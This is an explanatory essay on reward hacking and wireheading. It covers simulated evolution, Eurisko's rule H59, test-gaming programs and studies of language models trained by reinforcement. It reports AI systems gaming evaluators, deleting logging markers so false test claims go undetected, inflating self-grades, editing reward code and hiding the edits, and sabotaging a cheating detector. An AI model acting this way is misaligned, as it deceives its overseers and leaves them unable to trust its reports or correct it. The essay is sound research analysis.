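Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about gene counts. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a red door, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red doors. This holds only as long as reward depends on reaching the door. If the agent can raise its reward some other way during training, selection starts to favour whatever does so, and the training rule strengthens it.

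In the example with labour and the box, an untrained agent that tries the box on average once in a thousand steps has about a 37% chance of not finding it in its first thousand steps. When the agent does find the box, its adjustment is multiplied by a reward of 10 instead of 1. The standard theorems that learning ends in the best policy for getting reward assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner replies that no real agent explores so thoroughly, since one that did would soon destroy itself. But an agent can find one accessible box without trying every action.

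Other critics object that Turner's argument covers too few systems. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to his essay, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that plan. A program that predicts the reward of each possible future and picks the one with the highest is maximising predicted reward, even if it also acts from habit. Turner had limited his 2022 argument to methods that do not plan in this way, though he expected much of it to apply more widely. People also plan, at least for important decisions, and most don't wirehead, so planning alone does not determine an agent's goal.

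Cohen replies that an agent's deepest motive does not matter. An agent that plays many video games, works out from its reward what counts as success, and then pursues success will behave like a reward-maximiser, whether it loves reward or only likes winning. One critic answered with the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Another pointed out that a player who enjoys games may want the score it would have earned without cheating. These answers show that an agent can know where reward comes from without being forced to pursue it, but not which sort of agent training produces.

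Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He also expects intelligent trained agents to care somewhat about reward, but as a secondary matter.

In 2025 he said he thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022. His earlier argument relied on agents learning to value other things before they had any idea of reward, as children do. Language models read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He still predicts that standard training will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over finishing its task, where "reliably" means more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Experiments on trained agents could test this prediction.

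An agent that does not care about reward might still interfere with the reward button. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, remarked that a robot that cared about rubbish would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's goals. This would not be wireheading, but the developer would still lose control of the reward, and the robot would be as hard to correct as the rock collector that keeps away from its user.

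Turner advises developers to keep the button out of the agent's reach early in training, as a parent keeps cocaine out of a crib, until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Until then, the agent's own goals don't protect it, so the developer has to protect it.

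## Simulated evolution and programs that exploited their own selection

Researchers can run a population of simulated animals for thousands of generations and then start again, but they can't rerun the history of rats to see whether the ones with faulty reward systems died out. Some simulations have produced reward systems that helped the animals survive, as the selection argument predicts, while others have produced programs that wirehead.

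### Creatures that inherit their likes and dislikes

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Their creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, predators, trees to hide in and walls. Each creature has two small neural networks, and its genes set the starting weights of both. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a number for how good its situation is, and it stays the same for life. The action network chooses the next move, and it learns from

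reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier.

A creature that has inherited a liking for food gets a positive reward when it moves next to food, which makes it more likely to repeat the move. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) point out in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that nobody scores these creatures. A creature reproduces if it gathers enough energy before it starves or meets a predator.

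A mutant could be born with an evaluation network that rates everything as equally wonderful. Since the reward is the change in the evaluation, this mutant would never get any reward and would learn nothing, like the agent fixed at +15. It would have to survive using only its inborn movements.

Ackley and Littman compared simulated creatures that both evolved and learned with creatures that only evolved and creatures that only learned. Populations that did both lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times,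 for up to 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average steps survived | Runs that lasted all 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The new runs produced the same ranking as the original ones, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved, and evolution alone did worse than random movement. Two thousand steps may be too few for selection to do much. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules added about 200 steps to the best result.

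Selection may also stop maintaining a reward system that it has produced. In Ackley and Littman's early generations, the genes for liking food varied less between creatures than the genes for inborn movements. In later generations, creatures were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it, and the pattern reversed. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody has fully analysed this effect. If it is general, selection keeps a reward system accurate only while animals depend on it. When an animal's instincts are enough, a faulty reward system does little harm until the animal's surroundings change.

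### Why the best reward differs from fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the reward function whose learners have the highest average fitness across many randomly chosen environments. They kept fitness separate from reward. The experimenter calculates a fitness score from the learner's whole life, and the learner never sees it.

In one experiment, the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it was not hungry added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty learner could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with a different set of values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

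A function that gave the learner a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest it failed because its reward never goes below zero. The learner begins by valuing every action at about zero, so if hunger carries a small penalty, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it has not, and it explores. The best function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for only hungry, 0.5 for neither and 1.0 for only thirsty.

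Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one made a hungry learner prefer not to be thirsty. The ideal penalty for thirst was 0.04. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that learners drank a lot and ate too little. These learners did well by their own reward but poorly on the experimenter's measure, so the search rejected their reward functions.

In the other experiment, food was kept in closed boxes. A learner had to open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry learner less when a box was half-open than when none was. Learners with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food arrived. During that first half, they were working for a reward that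 brought no fitness, which from outside looks much like wireheading or play.

These experiments show that selecting for fitness can produce useful reward functions, but they are a weak test of wireheading. Singh and colleagues tested a list of reward functions instead of evolving them, and no learner had an action that could change its own reward.

In other simulations, reproduction depended more directly on behaviour. The agents in Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) decided when to mate and learned from a reward for energy. They learned to stop mating because it gained them no energy. Griffioen and colleagues fixed this by hand, adding a reward for mating itself, which they compare to an orgasm.

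*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) relied on selection to correct misleading rewards. Each agent inherited its reward function from a parent, and its chances of giving birth or dying depended on its age and energy. A liking for food evolved from random starting values. But some lineages also evolved a strong liking for moving about, which wasted energy, so selection does not remove every misleading reward.

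### Eurisko's rule H59

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s, discovered new concepts and new rules of thumb for finding more of them. Each concept or rule had a Worth of up to 1,000, which influenced how much the program used it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes a game of space battles in which the Worth of an energy gun fell from 500 to 100 as the gun proved to be of little use. Each concept also had a record of its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but the names of Eurisko's own rules gradually replaced his.

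H59, one of the first rules the program made, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that he and his colleagues were excited and at first could not see what made it so good. They found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Worth was supposed to track a rule's contribution. This was wireheading in the strict sense, because H59 raised its own Worth by altering the record of contributions.

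Another rule happened to produce H59, and the scoring kept it, though H59 had no model of Eurisko and no desire for credit. A population can likewise find by chance a method that none of its members could work out. This weakens one reason for Tomasik's guess that wireheading would be rare, which is that most agents are too simple to discover how to do it.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it. He lost little by doing this, because he had left the program's control code open so that Eurisko could improve it, and its attempts had only ever caused bugs.

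Eurisko created another bad rule by loosening an existing one, replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often than the original but was truly relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it without help. The program had compared this rule's test with actual results, whereas it accepted H59's entry in the list of discoverers without checking it.

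### Deleted answers and organisms that played dead

Computer scientists who evolve programs have long told each other stories like Lenat's. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions. It includes only stories that surprised the experimenters, so it does not show how often such things happen.

Most of these exploits are reward hacking. Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to cover ground quickly, and got tall, stiff ones that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before timing it. Researchers who evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program checked only that the list it returned was in order. One repaired version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Checking that the original items were still there would have caught this.

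Other cases are closer to wireheading. One project scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. All the other programs got full marks too, so the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over them, but selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones. Running the candidates without write access to the target files prevents this.

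Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands. Some applied a force that would have killed the pilot in a real landing. The number was so large that it overflowed, so the simulator recorded the force as zero and gave the programs a perfect score for gentleness.

Charles Ofria's organisms were short programs that copied themselves in a system called Avida, where the faster copiers took over. He wanted to study evolution without improvements in copying speed, so he added a second form of selection. He measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and killed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds levelled off for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, but outside the test they copied faster than ever.

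Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so a few passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

### Programs written by language models

In the older experiments, candidate programs changed at random. In the early 2020s, researchers began using large language models to write the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A language model writes programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each one. The better programs go back to the model, which uses them to write the next generation.

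The paper warns that AlphaEvolve sometimes finds loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. The user has to close such gaps with a stricter check, ideally a proof.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintended reward hacking in AlphaEvolve runs. The system was designing probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Separate test data were used to check the results. An early evolved probe missed 42% of the attacks that used known tricks for getting past safeguards, and a later one missed 11%. Overall, the later probe did about as well as the best human-designed probes.

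In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics chips, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. People who tried the code found that one program with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. The company then rewrote its tests.

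The closest match to H59 comes from Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code, and in the main experiment the share of real software problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a smaller experiment, they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. Each real use of a tool left a marker in the log, and a function checked for claims without markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions forbade this. It still made false claims, but the function could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues discovered the change because they had kept a record of every modification.

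Unlike H59, that agent's change was probably not a lucky accident. A language model that can read the code and the experiment's aim can propose an exploit directly, so these systems will probably find loopholes in fewer attempts than random mutation would need.

### Whether the agent can reach the measure

These cases support the last of the six conditions for the selection argument, that agents must be unable to tamper with whatever the selector measures. When they can tamper with it, selection favors wireheading instead of removing it.

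The earlier example, in which labour earns 1 point per step and the box displays 10 for no work, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one agent in a million uses the box, and each agent leaves copies in proportion to its score. If the selector counts work done, the box user leaves no copies. If it counts displayed points, the ratio of box users to labourers grows tenfold each generation, so box users make up half the population after six generations and 99% after eight. Under stricter selection, where agents leave copies in proportion to the square of the displayed score, box users reach half in three generations.

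A selector can also check a sample of agents and discard the cheats. Suppose it checks a share q of them, honest agents score h and cheats score f. Cheats then decline only if

(1 − q) × f < h, or q > 1 − h/f.

If h is 1 and f is 10, the selector must check more than 90% of agents. If cheats can display 1,000 points, it must check more than 99.9%, so spot checks work worst against the most extreme wireheading. Capping the score helps because it limits f. The formula assumes that cheats cannot tell when they are being checked, but Ofria's organisms evolved to detect this.

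### Can an animal fake its descendants?

Biological reproduction meets the condition better than any of these computer systems because an animal has no fitness score to alter. Lehman and colleagues note that nature has no explicit fitness function, and that genes simply persist if the organisms that carry them survive and reproduce.

Natural selection, though, favours genes that gain copies, and a gene can do this without helping the animal. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype passes it to 90% or more of his young instead of the usual half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies usually die or, if male, are sterile. An engineer who wanted healthy mice would call this an exploit, but in nature it counts as success because the t haplotype really does gain copies.

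Animals also act as selectors, and other animals can fake the signals they select by. A parent bird chooses which chick to feed by its open mouth and its calls. A single cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls as fast as a whole brood, and the warblers bring it as much food as they would a brood of their own. Responding to these calls reliably helped warblers raise their young until cuckoos evolved a way to trigger the same response.

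However well the cuckoo's call fools the warblers, they still lose their own eggs, which the cuckoo has thrown out of the nest. Bird species whose nests cuckoos have long used reject strange eggs more often than species whose nests cuckoos have never used.

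## Small trained agents given a way to raise their own reward

Training changes a single agent a little at a time, so it does not need a population. Two experiments tested whether training leads agents to wirehead when doing so is easy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents an action that reset their own needs, and Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let language models award themselves the grades that served as their reward. In both experiments wireheading took a single action, so an agent did not have to be clever to discover it.

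### Needs that grow and an action that resets them

Metoyer's agents moved around a small grid, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They could see only a 7×7 patch of squares. They had seven actions, one of which, called "done", had no effect. Reaching the goal at step t gave a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/640, and failing gave zero. A typical shortest solution took 17 steps, for a reward of about 0.98.

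An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, so it gets little to learn from. Designers often add a second reward to help, and Metoyer modelled one on hunger. Each agent had a need to explore, a need to grasp something and a need to open a door. All three started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount on every step, up to a limit of 1. Seeing a new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object removed the need to grasp, and changing the state of a door removed the need to open. The agent's overall drive was

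D = explore² + grasp² + open²

and the reward for each step was the fall in this drive:

relief = D before the step − D after the step.

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Over three steps, the relief adds up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃.

The middle terms cancel for an episode of any length. Since D is never negative, an agent can't collect more than 0.75 in total, and discounting later rewards can't raise that limit. An agent can drop the key and pick it up again for more relief, but this only returns the reward it lost while its need to grasp was growing. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target, because an agent has little to gain by taking them to extremes.

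In some runs, Metoyer changed "done" so that it set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode earns the agent the full 0.75. If needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each will be back at 0.1 after 16 steps. A second press then earns 0.03, which exactly offsets the 0.03 the agent has lost in the meantime. The action changes the needs that the reward function takes as input without changing the function itself, so it is reward tampering through false inputs.

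### How the agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps and began from a different random seed. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

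| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second task, agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. All 20 runs without the reset action solved the task, and none of the 20 runs with that action did.

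Agents also did worse with a signal they could reset than with no second reward. In the door task with normalisation on, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20 of 20, but making those needs resettable lowered it to 1 of 20.

The agents with the reset action picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of them. An agent choosing at random would press the reset on about 14% of steps. Metoyer's agents pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when needs grew faster, so they did not press it over and over as Olds's rats pressed the lever. The agents' choices stayed close to random throughout training. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper. The result counts as wireheading because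 the agents got their reward by tampering, but there is little sign that they were pursuing the reset.

### The best policy still reaches the goal

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. One that reaches it quickly gets nearly 1, plus whatever relief it collects on the way. To check that reaching the goal always earns more, Metoyer generated 200 layouts of the grid and used a program to find the shortest solution to each. With one or two presses of the reset added, these solutions earned at least 1.46 on every layout. Trained agents with the reset action averaged about 0.7 on the same layouts, collecting 93% to 96% of the possible relief but less than half of the possible reward.

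A perfect planner would therefore press the reset once or twice, gaining very little, and then go and open the door. In a simplified version of the task, the presses added only 0.012 to the total when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. Picking up the key and opening the door relieve the same needs, so the agent later gives up most of what it gains from an early press.

Ideal agents wirehead because the shortcut yields more reward than the task. Metoyer's agents failed even though the task yielded more, so the fault lay in how they learned, not in what was rewarded. Even if a design gives an agent no reason to abandon its task, ordinary training may not produce an agent that sticks to it. Selection might have done better than training. A developer who ran all 80 agents and kept those with the most reward, even counting relief from the reset as real reward, would probably have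 kept the two that solved the task.

Metoyer's check came after the experiments had finished. That matters less for a calculation than it would for a statistical pattern, because the limit of 0.75 follows from the formula whatever the agents did. However, the calculation covers only a sample of layouts and assumes a planner that sees the whole grid, while the agents saw only part of it.

### Why training might fail

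Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent choosing at random presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs close to zero, so it gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything. Without the reset, relief rewards an agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which leads it towards the goal. With the reset, those steps earn little relief because the agent's needs are already close to zero. The agent still gets a stream of small rewards for pressing at the right moment, and these may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

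The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and still ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success rate fell. Most had reached the goal by chance and did not learn from doing so.

PPO training also included a small bonus for unpredictable behavior, to encourage exploration. Since the agents that failed acted almost randomly, Metoyer calls this the most important setting left untested. If relief gives an agent hardly any reason to prefer one action to another, even a small bonus might keep its behavior random.

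Language models can fail to learn for the opposite reason, by settling on a strategy too early. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid tasks, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned visible reward, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Changing the bonus for unpredictable behaviour did not solve the problem. In at least one of these tasks the unsafe route also earned more visible reward, so the comparison with Metoyer's agents is only partial.

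Some of Metoyer's agents got stuck even though they had no reset action. When needs grew by 1/30 per step and normalisation was on, 18 of 20 ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up through most of the episode. This is reward hacking, but it did not benefit the agents overall. In a similar set of runs with faster growth, the agents kept their need to grasp low while their other needs rose to near the maximum, and their total relief was negative. The habit did not last in the second task, which all of the agents without a reset learned to solve.

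*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that tests one learning algorithm on two simple tasks. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses were not supported. The unsupported ones included the prediction that key-dropping would spread to the second task and an earlier theory of how the habit forms. No outside service recorded when the predictions were written, so readers have to take Metoyer's word for it. These problems mostly affect the explanations. Metoyer correctly predicted the fall from 71 solved runs to 2, which is far too large to be chance.

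### Charging for the reset

Metoyer also made agents pay for each press, with normalisation on and needs growing by 1/160 per step.

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Agents averaging at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

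A penalty of 0.1 for using the action was enough to make the agents solve the task in all 20 runs. This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only 3 would succeed. The agents learned more slowly than those without the action, which succeeded in about 90% of episodes averaged over training, compared with 60% for the penalized agents.

In the simplified task, a perfect planner stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents should therefore have had little reason to press the reset at a penalty of 0.01, but they still pressed it about 27 times an episode. Those presses lost them 0.27 in total, well below the 0.75 of relief available. At 0.1 each, the same presses would have lost them 2.7, more than three times the relief. This may be why the higher penalty worked, although a single press at the start still brought an immediate net gain of 0.65.

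### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's experiment has no ceiling on the total reward, and in their setup wireheading really is the best policy. Their proof is short. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. An honest action earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and a wireheading action is always available and always earns 1. An agent that wireheads forever gets

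1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that works for one step and then does whatever is best gets at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

The first minus the second is 1 − r, which is positive, so wireheading is better at every step, however patient the agent is. Africa and Ting call this a dominance lemma.

The lemma assumes that the wireheading action is always available. If wireheading could lead a developer to switch the agent off, the agent would no longer be sure of receiving a reward of 1 on every later step, and the proof would fail.

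To test the idea, Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
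|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward, not from asking the model to grade itself.

Summaries gave the clearest result. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy levelled off around 0.5. The average grade exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.41, two to three times the excess for arithmetic. In the Honest condition, the excess stayed between −0.02 and 0.03. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so strict external scoring may explain part of the low accuracy, but this would affect both conditions.

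However, in an abstract of the same work on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Africa and Ting write that models in the Honest condition, whose grades do not set the reward, may still be overconfident, to a smaller but significant degree. In both accounts, tying grades to reward makes the inflation worse.

In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral learned to do the arithmetic while also overstating its grades. This does not contradict the lemma, because the reward depends only on the grade. A correct sum and a wrong one earn the same reward if both are given a perfect grade, so the reward favors neither.

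The reason Mistral learned the sums at all is less clear. Training may have strengthened the answer and the grade together. If Mistral at first gave correct sums higher grades, training would have favoured them until every grade reached the maximum. After that, every answer would earn the same reward, and the model would have nothing further to learn from. Africa and Ting did not test this explanation.

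Llama inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral. Africa and Ting take this as evidence that larger models wirehead more, but comparing two models of nearly the same size from different companies can't show that.

### What happens with longer training and a separate judge

Models trained on a reward they generate themselves may not stay competent for long. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that earned reward by giving the answer that most of their own attempts agreed on. Their accuracy on test questions peaked and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By the end, the models gave almost the same final answer whatever the question, so their attempts agreed perfectly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that several other groups have seen models eventually hack such rewards or collapse. Mistral's 500 rounds may have been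 too few to show this.

A model can also judge its answers after finishing them, instead of grading each one as it writes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged whether they were correct without seeing the solutions, and then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

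The model had learned to make more convincing mistakes, so a more lenient judge does not fully explain the result. On a smaller set of questions, Zhou had the original judge, unchanged, grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Learning to write such answers is closer to reward hacking than to Africa and Ting's wireheading, because the answers exploit a flaw in the judge without changing its verdicts directly. The answers also misled other companies' models. Even when Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, they passed 55% of the wrong answers.

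As in the Honest condition, the inflation disappeared when reward came from outside. Zhou rewarded answers for matching the true solution, and the judge's acceptance rate did not drift away from accuracy, which rose slightly.

Accurate models have less room to inflate. A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy is at most

1 − accuracy.

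When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more weakly, apparently because that model graded its own work more strictly from the start.

### What each remedy assumes

Penalizing wireheading requires somebody to detect it and to apply the penalty where the agent can't interfere. Metoyer could do both easily, because the program detected when an agent pressed the reset and subtracted the penalty from the task reward, which the reset did not affect. If an agent could also cancel the penalty, the penalty would not deter it.

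The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the reward gained. Metoyer's agents could gain at most 0.75 in an episode, so a small penalty on each press soon outweighed the benefit. In Africa and Ting's setup, the model can gain reward again on every step. If its summaries deserve a grade of r, the penalty for each perfect grade must exceed 1 − r. Weaker models therefore need larger penalties. A model whose summaries deserve 0.5 needs a penalty of more than 0.5, and one whose summaries deserve 0.1 needs more than 0.9.

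Nobody can tell an inflated grade from a deserved one without checking the answer. Suppose the developer checks a share q of the answers and fines the model whenever it has inflated its grade. Raising a grade from r to 1 then stops paying once

q × fine > 1 − r.

If r is 0.5 and one answer in ten is checked, the penalty must be more than 5, which is five times the highest grade. It must also be subtracted from a reward that the model does not set for itself.

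Separating the grade from the reward, as in the Honest condition, avoids having to choose a charge but assumes that a trustworthy external score exists. Arithmetic has one, though developers turn to self-grading largely because external scores are expensive or, for work such as summaries, hard to define. If the external score comes from another model, Zhou's results suggest that the trained model may learn to fool that model too.

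Zhou's partial solution is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is judging. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. In Zhou's tests, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%, and the share stayed at zero when the method supplied the reward during training. The method needs no answer key, but the judge must be able to solve the problem, and the problem must have a single answer, which a task like writing a summary does not.

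In the abstract on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades even if its reward is fully separate from them, for example to influence whether its developer deploys it. Neither of the models they trained showed any sign of this, and nothing depended on the grade in the Honest condition.

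## Large language models trained by reinforcement

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use reinforcement learning on models much larger than those Africa and Ting trained, and paying customers use these models to write software and operate computers. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model trained to imitate human ratings. Because the models can run code, they can sometimes access the program that scores them, as H59 could access Eurisko's list of discoverers.

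People use "reward hacking" to mean three things that need separate evidence. A model may exploit a flawed test, for example by writing code that handles only the examples the test checks. It may alter the scoring process (reward tampering) by editing the tests or making them report a pass without running. Or it may pursue reward as an end in itself, which is a motive rather than an action.

Developers usually stop training a model once they release it, so a deployed model has no reward signal to increase. If it cheats, it is probably repeating a habit it learned in training. The training process, developers' release decisions and customers' purchases can all select for or against such habits.

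### From flattery to the reward code

A model can learn to tamper with its reward without having had the chance to do so in training. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first stage rewarded the model for echoing users' political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Denison and colleagues then tested the model on a task they never trained it on, in which it had access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

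After the curriculum, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 137 per 100,000), and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 3 per 100,000. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even a tampering rate of one in 730 matters a great deal if training rewards the behaviour. A model that tampers this often has a 75% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.9% chance in 5,000, and training could then strengthen the behaviour. Denison and colleagues did not train the model on rewards gained by tampering, so their experiment shows where tampering can start but not whether it would become more common.

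Denison and colleagues tested whether later training could remove reward tampering. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. Training it not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but some remained. The set-up was artificial, because they told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space to plan in. Anthropic did not claim that the models it was then selling would behave this way.

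### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study with more realistic tasks. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), the researchers took a model that had been trained only to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. One method was a command that ends a test program early so that it appears to report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement on programming tasks from earlier Claude training runs, choosing ones they knew allowed cheating.

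The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. Other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same point in training, although nobody had rewarded the model for them. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it sabotaged the work in 12% of trials, for example by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting cheating. When they asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved.

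These figures describe what can happen after a model learns to cheat. They don't measure how often ordinary training leads to cheating, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose the vulnerable tasks.

One remedy, training on human ratings, made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming, which could mislead a developer who tested it mainly by talking to it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a second remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to think of itself as breaking rules. Anthropic says it now uses this method, called inoculation prompting, when it trains Claude.

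Giving a model permission to cheat reduces the harm that spreads from cheating, but it gives the model no reason to cheat less. In separate work on the method, Anthropic found that researchers may struggle to predict which wording will work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

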